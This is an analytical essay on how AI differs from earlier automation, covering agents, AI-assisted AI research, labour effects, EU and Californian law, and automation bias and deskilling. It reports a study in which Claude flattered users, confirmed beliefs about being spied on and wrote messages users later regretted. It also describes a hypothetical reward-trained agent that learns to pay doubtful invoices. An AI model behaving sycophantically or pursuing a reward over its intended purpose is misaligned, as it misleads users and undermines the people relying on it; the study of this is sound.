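Learning changes where rules come from, and agents also change when somebody decides what will happen. Companies that manage their processes formally draw a model of the process, run it, study the results, improve the model, and then repeat the cycle. An auditor can read the approved model before the company uses it to process any invoices.

*Process Automation Revisited* (Hafner, 2026) examines leading automation platforms and argues that agents cause a "lifecycle collapse", in which modelling, execution and improvement merge into one continuous loop because the agent works out the process as it goes. This makes the system less likely to fail when it meets an exception. It also leaves what Hafner calls an accountability gap, because the company has no approved process model to compare the agent's actions against.

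Version A follows a written procedure, dated and perhaps signed, when the warehouse reports five lamps missing. Version D works out what to do when the invoice arrives. An auditor can later see in the log that the agent wrote to the supplier, but can't check whether it followed the procedure unless the company wrote one down.

The collapse may be only partial. Hafner studied platforms, not how companies use them, and a platform that lets an agent replan everything may mostly run fixed workflows. People also still decide a good deal in advance, such as which tools the agent has and the largest payment it can make. The earlier boundary was not perfectly firm either, because rules could already change during a run in the ad hoc workflows that the Workflow Management Coalition described. But a person usually made those changes, and an auditor could ask that person why. When an agent changes its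 plan, the only record of the reason is text that the model wrote.

AI therefore differs most clearly from earlier automation in its mechanism. The difference is smallest in version B, where a learned component feeds a process that people designed, and largest in version D.

### AI in the work of building AI

AI systems now do part of the work of developing their successors, which RPA bots never did, and some people see this as a further break from process automation. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* claims that America's leading AI companies have begun to automate large fractions of their research and engineering, and predicts that within a year or two each company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it software.

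Even if AI takes over a large share of this work, the pace of research may rise only modestly. Suppose a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If AI does a quarter of the work five times faster (*f* = 0.25 and *s* = 5), the overall pace rises by a factor of 1.25. Even if that quarter took no time at all, the factor would be only 1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.33. To double the pace, even a very fast AI system would have to take over more than half of the work. The calculation is crude, because AI can also help with work that people still lead, and a quarter of the tasks may not take a quarter of the time. But it explains why AI can do a large share of the tasks while the overall pace rises only modestly. It also suggests that further increases in the share matter more as the share rises.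 At 90%, the limit would be a factor of ten.

Narayanan treats self-improvement as the one development that could end the continuity he describes. He says the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and he doubts that a single milestone will bring one. He notes that "an AI system that built its successor" could describe a model that proposes thousands of small changes to a design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work, which researchers have done with simpler programs for years. It could also describe a model that replaces the creativity of the worldwide research community. Present systems are closer to the first, because it is much easier to verify that a model is faster or cheaper than that a research idea is good.

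His group is testing this by giving agents a few thousand dollars and a research question from a paper that is finished but not yet public. The agents can't look up the answer, and the paper's authors can judge their work. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an account of the first two cases, titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Two cases are limited evidence, particularly when new models appear every few months.

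Technology helped to build itself before AI. Engineers use machine tools to make machine tools, and they design computer chips on computers. The share of the thinking that AI contributes may be new, but by the calculation above, that share would have to be large to change the pace of research much.

### Effects on work

The remaining question is whether AI will change people's jobs as earlier automation did. Autor and colleagues give a precise account of the earlier pattern. In their model, an economy's output is

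*Q* = (*L*_R + *C*)^(1−β) × *L*_N^β

where *L*_R is routine labour, *L*_N is nonroutine labour, *C* is computing, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Routine labour and computing are added together, so either can replace the other. As computing gets cheaper, the pay for routine work falls with it. Nonroutine labour multiplies the result, so cheaper computing makes it more valuable. With β = ½, four times as much routine input doubles what an extra hour of nonroutine work adds.

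American data from 1960 to 1998 fit this well. From the 1970s, people spent less of their working time on routine tasks and more on nonroutine ones, mostly in the industries that computerised fastest. In the 1960s, before computers were common, the shift in those industries was too small to be significant. Autor and colleagues estimate that the model explains 60% of the rise in demand for college graduates relative to other workers between 1970 and 1998.

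One extra term shows what is at stake with AI. If *A* stands for AI that can do nonroutine work, the formula becomes

*Q* = (*L*_R + *C*)^(1−β) × (*L*_N + *A*)^β

If AI can replace people in every nonroutine task, cheap AI holds down the pay for nonroutine work just as cheap computing did for routine work, and the people who gained from the last wave of automation could lose from this one. In the less extreme case where some tasks still need a person, labor in those tasks takes the place of *L*_N in the original formula, and the old pattern continues, but fewer people gain.

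Narayanan argues in his keynote that such tasks remain, using the example of software engineering. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the engineer can take responsibility for. Coding agents speed up the coding, which was only about a third of the work. He adds that the number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that the profession would nearly vanish within five years. He also says that employment among translators is roughly stable, but this is a weak example because he and Kapoor named translation in a 2025 essay as one of the few occupations with substantial job losses.

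In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change mainly because organisations adopt technology slowly. When factories first got electricity, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric one and left everything else in place, which brought little benefit. The gains came about 40 years later, after companies had rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, and add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

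Adoption has been even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The two researchers compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old methods. A tool that the health-software company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why people are cautious. It looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect an infection.

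Reliability is a related obstacle. Narayanan's keynote reports that over about two years the accuracy of leading models on two sets of agent tasks rose dramatically, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Two agents that each settle 70% of invoices would get the same score on most tests, even if one always succeeds with the same 70% and the other fails at random on any invoice three times in ten. A company could give the first agent the invoices it settles and keep the rest, but a clerk would have to check all of the second agent's work.

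Figures on use are consistent with slow adoption. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, an opinion column, cites a global survey by the consultancy PwC in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. The first survey is now two years old, and neither provides much information about people who use these tools all day.

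AI may not face the same frictions as electricity did. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers reached 20% in three. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the comparison ignores how little many people use AI and how much a computer cost. But the second point also counts against them, because a lower price is itself a weaker friction. An agent that works through existing screens doesn't need a new factory either. RPA vendors made the same promise, but the hospital and the company that Wornow and colleagues studied still spent a year or more getting one bot to work.

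Some uses avoid the frictions almost entirely. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay, concede that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm with AI. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of jobs but considers AI "abnormal" because its risks can surprise even its developers. They respond that society can prepare its defences, but that argument is separate from the one about slow adoption. AI companies are another exception. Their staff know the tools well and can change their own procedures quickly, so slow adoption should hold AI back least in AI research.

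Even gradual change could leave people with a different kind of job. Narayanan compares the future office worker to a crane operator, who lets the machine do the heavy lifting and stays in control. Hafner warns of a "deskilling paradox" in this arrangement, where people who only state what they want gradually lose the detailed procedural knowledge they need to notice a subtle mistake. A crane operator can see when the load is in the wrong place, but a clerk who has never matched an invoice by hand may not realise that the agent didn't open the contract.

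## Where the law draws the line

Legislators have to say which software their AI rules cover, even if they don't decide whether AI continues process automation. The EU's AI Act defines AI by how a system gets from inputs to outputs. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects a person, whatever kind of program it uses. California's rules on automated decisions work in much the same way as Article 22.

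### Seven elements, one of which excludes a script

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an "AI system", and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide that definition into seven elements. Version A of the invoice system, the script with four comparisons, meets nearly all of them.

| Element | How the Commission reads it | Version A |
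|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | It runs on hardware and software | Yes |
| Autonomy | It can produce an output that nobody controls by hand | Yes |
| Adaptiveness after release | It may learn while in use, but doesn't have to | Not required |
| Objectives | Developers encoded a goal, or someone can deduce one | Arguably, "pay only what we owe" |
| Inference | It uses machine learning, or reasons from encoded knowledge | No |
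| Outputs | It produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Yes |
| Influence | Its outputs affect a physical or digital environment | Yes, it moves money |

The autonomy element excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. An agent that needs approval for every action meets it, and so does a payroll script. The Commission tells providers to consider a system's degree of autonomy when they plan human oversight, but the definition requires no particular degree. The autonomy element therefore does not distinguish version C, where code fixes the steps, from version D, where the model chooses them.

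Learning after release is optional under Article 3(1), which says only that a system "may" adapt. A definition that required continued learning would exclude any language model with frozen parameters.

The Commission defines explicit objectives as goals that a developer encodes directly, such as a cost function to minimise or a reward to accumulate. Implicit objectives can be deduced from a system's behaviour or underlying assumptions, and may come from the training data. Version E's reward for settled invoices is explicit. If training also left it with a tendency to pay doubtful bills, a regulator could count that as an implicit objective without first choosing between theories of goal-directedness.

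The Commission also separates a system's objectives from its intended purpose, the use its provider has in mind. Version E's purpose is to pay suppliers correctly, while its objective may be to get invoices settled. *How to Define an AI System under the AI Act* (Bellon, Capel and colleagues, 2025), a guide from a European confederation of data protection organisations, accepts that AI systems can develop objectives that nobody formulated. It adds that having objectives isn't enough to distinguish AI from other algorithms. A spam filter would easily meet this element of the definition.

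### What "infer" means

The legal distinction therefore depends almost entirely on inference. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says the definition shouldn't cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It then names two families of techniques that allow a system to infer: machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which work from knowledge that people have encoded.

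In a narrow sense, inference means getting an output from an input. Every program does that, including version A when it turns two quantities and two prices into a payment. The Commission therefore reads "infers how to generate outputs" more broadly, to include the building phase, when a system derives a model or algorithm from data. Version B's document reader learned how to find a total through training, whereas version A's programmers worked out its comparisons themselves.

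So far the line is clear, and it depends on where the rules came from. Expert systems don't fit it. People wrote the medical rules in MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections, and MYCIN made inferences only when it was in use. The Commission still counts early medical expert systems as AI, on the ground that they "learn from knowledge" encoded by experts. This is a very loose use of "learn". The legal blog Data Protection Report, which analysed the February 2025 draft of the guidelines, attributes the problem to recital 12, which seems to exclude rules written by people but then include techniques that run on them.

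Both make sense if the recital excludes written rules that merely *execute operations*. On this reading, software is AI if its designers leave the answer to be worked out, whether by training or by reasoning, and ordinary software if they wrote every path. Version A is therefore ordinary software, while MYCIN is AI because it combined its rules into conclusions that its developers had never considered.

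### The exclusions

The Commission's own exclusions don't follow that reading. They fall into four groups:

- **Basic data processing** follows fixed instructions. Examples are a database query for last month's customers, a standard spreadsheet and a chart of sales by region.
- **Classical heuristics** are rules of thumb and search procedures that involve no learning from data.
- **Simple prediction** covers systems that do no better than a basic statistical rule, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.
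- **Aids to mathematical optimisation** include learned models that speed up an established calculation, such as the physics of clouds in a weather forecast.

The Commission's example of classical heuristics is a chess program that uses minimax search. Yet minimax is a search method, and the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI. The Commission explains that such programs apply predefined rules and need no prior learning, but the same was true of MYCIN. Nobody wrote down the chess program's moves, so it has to work out its answer at least as much as MYCIN did. I can't find a principle that counts MYCIN as AI and excludes the chess program.

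The Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI but later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" that can't handle complex situations. It doesn't explain how to tell the two kinds apart.

Some of the invoice company's software is also borderline. Its hand-written program for choosing payment dates searches for the schedule with the lowest total cost. Optimising for an explicit objective suggests that the program is AI, but it may also be a long-established technique applied by fixed rules, which suggests that it isn't. Another program learned the $5,750 threshold from five past decisions, but the result is so basic that it probably counts as simple prediction.

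The wording on simple prediction, which excludes systems "due to its performance", has a similarly odd result. Suppose the company trains a large neural network to forecast next month's bills, and its forecasts are no better than the average of past months. Read literally, the exclusion would cover the network because it predicts poorly.

### The dispute over logistic regression

The exclusion that affects the most people concerns logistic regression. This method estimates the probability of an event, such as a borrower failing to repay, from facts *x*₁ to *x*ₖ about the person:

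*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ)))

A program fits the weights *w* to past cases, so it learns them from data in the same sense that version B's reader learns its parameters. Lenders and insurers have used this method for decades.

The guidelines exclude systems that improve or accelerate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could exclude regression itself from the Act, or only tools for speeding it up. Data Protection Report read it as excluding regression itself, and said this could be hugely important for lenders and insurers because it might take many of their scoring systems out of the Act.

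*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), by the campaign group Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), points out that the Commission contrasts adjustments that make a calculation run better with adjustments to a "decision making" model. ICCL concludes that the AI Act's definition covers a regression that helps decide who gets public assistance, because that regression is a decision-making model. ICCL also finds a conflict with recital 12 of the Act, under which inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". The Commission accepts that the excluded methods can infer but says they don't go beyond basic data processing.

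ICCL has the stronger argument. Fitting weights to data on past borrowers is plainly learning, and the Commission's other examples of optimisation concern weather and satellites, not decisions about people. But specialists read the same paragraph in two ways, and the Commission kept the disputed wording in its July 2025 text.

ICCL, which considers a method's age irrelevant, also objects to the suggestion that a method may count as basic because it has been "used in consolidated manner for many years". Data Protection Report suggests the age test may exist because the Act is meant for new technologies whose risks people don't yet understand. But expert systems and neural networks are both decades old, so the test would exclude some systems that the Commission includes. An old method can also do new harm when an organisation applies it to a different group of people.

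### In defence of a loose definition

The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically or expecting a complete list of the systems it covers and excludes. Each system needs its own assessment. Bellon and colleagues think this flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly.

This is a reasonable defence, because a precise list of techniques would go out of date, and a vendor could escape it by rewriting a product with an unlisted method. The definition is also only the first of two tests for the heaviest duties. The system must also have a risky use, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to have no regulatory requirements under the Act, so including a harmless system in the definition usually adds little burden.

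Wrongly excluding a system can cost much more, because a scoring tool judged not to be AI is never checked for prohibited or high-risk use. Flexibility doesn't help a lender that has to decide today whether to spend money on compliance, when fines for high-risk systems can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. Data Protection Report advises companies to reverse the law's order and ask first whether they use the software for something prohibited or high-risk, and only then whether it is AI.

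The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), adopted on 8 July, left the definition in Article 3(1) unchanged, though it changed the meaning of "safety component" and added definitions of smaller companies. A comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also marks no change to Article 3(1). The reform postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as benefit decisions and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the definition.

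### Laws that start from effect

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the rule as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as necessity for a contract or the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on either of these two exceptions must still let the person reach a human being and contest the decision. Article 22 does not depend on machine learning, so it can cover a loan refusal made by a hand-written rule as well as one made by a neural network.

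It is harder to say what counts as the decision when software produces a number and a person acts on it. The Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023 in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit bureau SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated probabilities and the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise both companies could avoid the rule, because the lender would have a person in the process and the bureau would have made no decision. The Court didn't need to ask whether the score came from a regression, a neural network or a table of points, a question on which readers of the AI Act guidelines disagree.

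California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, under the state's consumer privacy law, cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. Even a spreadsheet can qualify if it is used this way. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work or healthcare have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will have to notify people before using the technology, explain on request how they used it and, with exceptions, let people opt out.

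To count as involved under the regulations, a person must know how to interpret the output, must examine it together with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the result. A clerk who clicks "approve" on a hundred recommendations an hour would probably fail this test.

### A proposal to put technique into the GDPR

The Commission has proposed loosening Article 22, which still applies unchanged. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would abandon the current structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise between member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has a position too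 (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

Another part of the same package would give AI special treatment. *AI* (2026), a statement by the Austrian privacy group noyb, says the agreed text would generally make it lawful to process personal data "in the context of AI". Max Schrems, its chairman, objects in Cybernews' *EU AI data plan could open Europeans’ data to Big Tech* that something illegal in a spreadsheet would become legal with an AI agent. His group is campaigning against the text, and its account may be too sweeping. An earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, still let a person's rights override a company's interest in using the data.

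That draft also gave "AI system" the same meaning as in the AI Act. If the final law does so, companies could have reason to argue both sides of the same definition. A credit bureau might want its regression to count as ordinary statistics under the AI Act, to avoid the duties that apply to AI, but as AI under the GDPR, to gain a permission.

### The five invoice systems under both kinds of law

Effect-based rules protect individuals, so suppose the supplier is a freelancer who lives on the income from her invoices, and a refusal would seriously affect her. The table assumes the company runs each version in the typical way.

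| Version | AI system under the AI Act? | Who refuses an invoice? | Automated decision under Article 22? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Script | No | A clerk, after a failed match | No |
| B. Script with trained reader | Yes, at least the reader | A clerk, after a failed match | No |
| C. Workflow with language model | Yes | Code or a person, depending on the route | Only on routes without a real review |
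| D. LLM agent | Yes | The model | Yes |
| E. Agent trained by reward | Yes | The model | Yes |

The answers in the last column depend on how the company staffs the process. If it sets version A to reject every failed match without human review, version A makes automated decisions too. If a clerk seriously reviews each of version D's refusals, version D no longer makes automated decisions. The AI Act column stays the same in both cases. California's rules would give broadly the same answers as Article 22 if refusing a freelancer's bill counts as a decision about her pay.

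Being an AI system has only modest consequences here, because paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the company uses version B, C, D or E, but not version A, the amended Act requires it to support its staff's understanding of AI, though not to guarantee any particular level. Version D also writes to suppliers, so its provider may have to make sure the people who receive its messages know the messages come from an AI system.

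### What each kind of law misses

A law that defines its scope by technique can fail to cover serious harm from simple software. If three benefit offices wrongly refused the same applicants, one using hand-written rules, one logistic regression and one a neural network, the AI Act's high-risk duties would cover the neural network, probably the regression, and not the hand-written rules, although the applicants would lose the same money. Australia's Robodebt scheme used only fixed calculations, and it wrongly demanded repayments from people on benefits.

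Article 22 would cover all three offices if nobody reviewed the refusals. But it treats them alike even where the technique makes a practical difference, such as in how an auditor can check them. The AI Act's high-risk rules require testing and documentation before a system goes into use, which helps more when nobody can check the system by reading it.

Effect-based laws also do little to regulate actions that aren't decisions about a person. If version D pays a forged invoice from a limited company, Article 22 doesn't apply, because no individual has been subject to an automated decision. Version D counts as an AI system under the AI Act, but the Act's duties for this use would do almost nothing to stop the payment. The company using version D would have to rely on its own controls, such as a limit in the payment tool, to prevent the payment, and on ordinary contract and fraud law to get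 its money back.

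## How tools without goals can control their users

Article 22 protects people from decisions that software makes about them, but software without a goal can also direct the people who use it. In this section, a tool controls a person to the extent that it determines what they do and they can't readily refuse.

Both conditions come in degrees. A route planner determines which way many drivers turn, but it has little control because a driver can ignore it without penalty. Suppose the invoice company's accounting system blocks every payment that version A hasn't approved. The clerk then has to wait for the script, even though the script has no goal.

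Refusing a tool can be hard for at least four reasons. The tool may act against a person faster or more persistently than the person can resist (override). A person who could refuse may follow the tool without checking it (deference). People may lose the ability to do the job, or to judge the tool's work, without help (loss of skill). An organisation or a whole society may arrange its rules, jobs and aims around the tool, which makes refusing it very difficult (restructuring).

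### A rule that acted against its pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, had a flight-control program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the aviation website AirlineRatings, Boeing designed MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose pointed too high. People had written its entire rule, which used the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up and this angle was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The pilot could reverse this with a switch on the control column, but if the angle still read too high about five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

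On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, took off from Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor that kept reading too high whatever the aircraft did. The pilots kept raising the nose and MCAS, an automated flight-control function, kept lowering it, until the aircraft crashed into the sea and killed all 189 people on board. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after MCAS again acted on a false reading. A thermostat whose thermometer is stuck at 10 °C fails in a similar way, because it keeps heating even though heating can't change the reading.

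The pilots could have stopped MCAS with two switches between their seats, which cut power to the motor that moved the tail. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had used them after the same fault and landed safely. But Boeing hadn't told pilots about MCAS. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* quotes the head of the Indonesian investigation, who called the feature's design and certification "inadequate" and said that neither the flight manual nor crew training covered it. The crew of Flight 610 therefore had only minutes to work out that a program they had never heard of was moving the tail.

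AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Boeing's hazard rating for an MCAS failure depended on assumptions about how crews would respond, and the Indonesian investigators found these assumptions wrong for a program that could activate repeatedly.

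MCAS wasn't the only cause. The Indonesian report, which has 322 pages and 89 findings, does not attribute the crash to any single cause (Bellamy, 2019). It describes a misaligned sensor, gaps in pilot reporting and training, design flaws, and a breakdown in certification oversight. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists nine contributing factors from the report, including the decision to make MCAS depend on a single sensor. A different decision at any of several points might have saved the aircraft, but once MCAS activated, the pilots had very little time to find the right switches.

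### Following advice that the instruments contradict

A tool that only displays advice can also determine what people do if they act on the advice without checking it. Psychologists call the tendency to do this automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in an experiment for their 1999 paper, "Does automation bias decision-making?" Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

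Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

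| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions.

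They still did better overall. Compared with the other group, they gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost about 6 on the 12 where the aid failed. That is a gain of 0.127 per ordinary event and a loss of 0.516 per failure, so the two balance when the share of failures *f* satisfies

0.127 × (1 − *f*) = 0.516 × *f*

which gives *f* ≈ 0.20. At these rates the aid would do more good than harm as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. The rates would probably change with a worse aid, since the students who thought it gave more wrong instructions also made fewer errors.

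The students who used the aid followed it even though they underestimated its reliability, so blind faith in the computer doesn't explain these results. The aid announced 94% of events, but on average these students thought it announced about 81%. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify each instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside it. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the average number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

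Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a similar result with professional pilots rather than students at a simple simulator. During a simulated flight, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, though they said afterwards that such a message wasn't enough to diagnose a fire without other signs. Doctors make the same kind of error with newer software. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when a decision-support system gave them wrong suggestions.

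By the definition above, this is a weak form of control, because the students could have checked a gauge and refused. But checking every instruction takes the effort that the aid is meant to save. A clerk who receives a hundred payment recommendations an hour has 36 seconds for each one, which isn't enough time to open the contract. Experts may also find it safer to agree with an AI system than to overrule it and have to defend that decision if they turn out to be wrong, says Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

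### People who ask a chatbot what to do

The students hadn't asked for the instructions they received, but people who use a language model often ask it what to do in parts of life where no gauge shows the right answer.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, or their value judgements or actions don't fit their own values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for these outcomes. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-point scale from "none" to "severe".

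| What the conversation showed | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

The signs in the last two rows come from conversations rated moderate or severe, so the table doesn't show that most severe conversations led to harm. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

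In some conversations, the model wrote complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and users appeared to send them with few or no changes. About 50 users later expressed regret over messages to partners or relatives, saying things such as "it wasn't me". In other conversations, the model confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were spying on them. The model rarely invented claims outright. The most common problem was sycophancy, in which the model agreed with or flattered users, who then built on its agreement. This process doesn't require Claude to have goals of its own.

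These rates are rough. Claude's ratings came within one point of a human's more than 95% of the time, but random ratings on a four-point scale would do so about 63% of the time. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't tell what most users did next, and they think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. Anthropic employs several of the researchers, and other chatbots may have different rates.

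It is hard to call most of this control, since a user can close the window. But users seldom pushed back, and they gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more approval than average. Training a model to earn that approval may teach it to encourage more deference. Sharma and colleagues tested this by selecting the answers rated highest by a scoring model of the kind Anthropic uses in training. The share of disempowering answers did not greatly change. In a separate sample of rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people who left ratings may also have changed.

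### When people can no longer do the job

A person who relies on a tool for long enough may lose the ability to work without it. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in "Ironies of Automation", an essay about industrial plant operators. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible, but the operators still have to do whatever the designer couldn't automate. Bainbridge calls this remaining work "an arbitrary collection of tasks" (reprinted in Inner Airmanship, *Isn't it ironic, don't you think?*, 2018).

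One of these tasks is to take over when the automatic system fails. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. This skill fades without practice, so someone who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become inexperienced again. Takeovers also usually happen when something has gone wrong, and Bainbridge argues that the operator then needs more skill than normal.

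Bainbridge wrote about valves and control panels, and Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a similar effect in doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres began to use software that marks possible growths on the screen, but only on certain days. The researchers could therefore compare how well the same 19 doctors performed without the software before and after its introduction. The doctors had been in practice for an average of 27.6 years.

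Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the following three months, on days without the software, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. This was a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before.

The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's article that the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. He says the doctors may therefore have been tired or hurried. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed.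 *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study, and lists seasonal variation as another possible cause.

A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before they used similar software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

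| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds after the software was removed were 0.93 times those before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Budzyń and colleagues' figure of 0.69 lies outside that range, but the two studies measured different things. The Norwegian trial ignored growths smaller than 5 mm and tested doctors after the software was gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Together, the two studies fit a change of habit better than a lasting loss of skill.

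Even a temporary loss of skill makes a tool harder to give up, because a doctor who finds fewer growths without the software has a stronger reason to keep using it. But not every lost skill gives a tool control over its user. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a traveller who can no longer navigate by the stars but is just as able to go where she wants with GPS. The loss matters more when people need the skill to check the tool, as in the deskilling that Hafner warns about.

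### Aims that change to fit the tool

Organisations can become dependent on tools too. In his 1977 book *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner called one form of this "reverse adaptation". Mars Hill Audio, which published an excerpt, explains the term as people adjusting their goals to match the technical means they have.

Suppose the invoice company set out to buy the best lamps it could afford. Version A can't read handwritten bills, so the purchasing department gradually stops ordering from small workshops that send them. A few years later, its written policy is to prefer "suppliers with compatible billing". The company now chooses lamps partly by whether the script can process the supplier's bills, even though the script never rejected a workshop's lamps.

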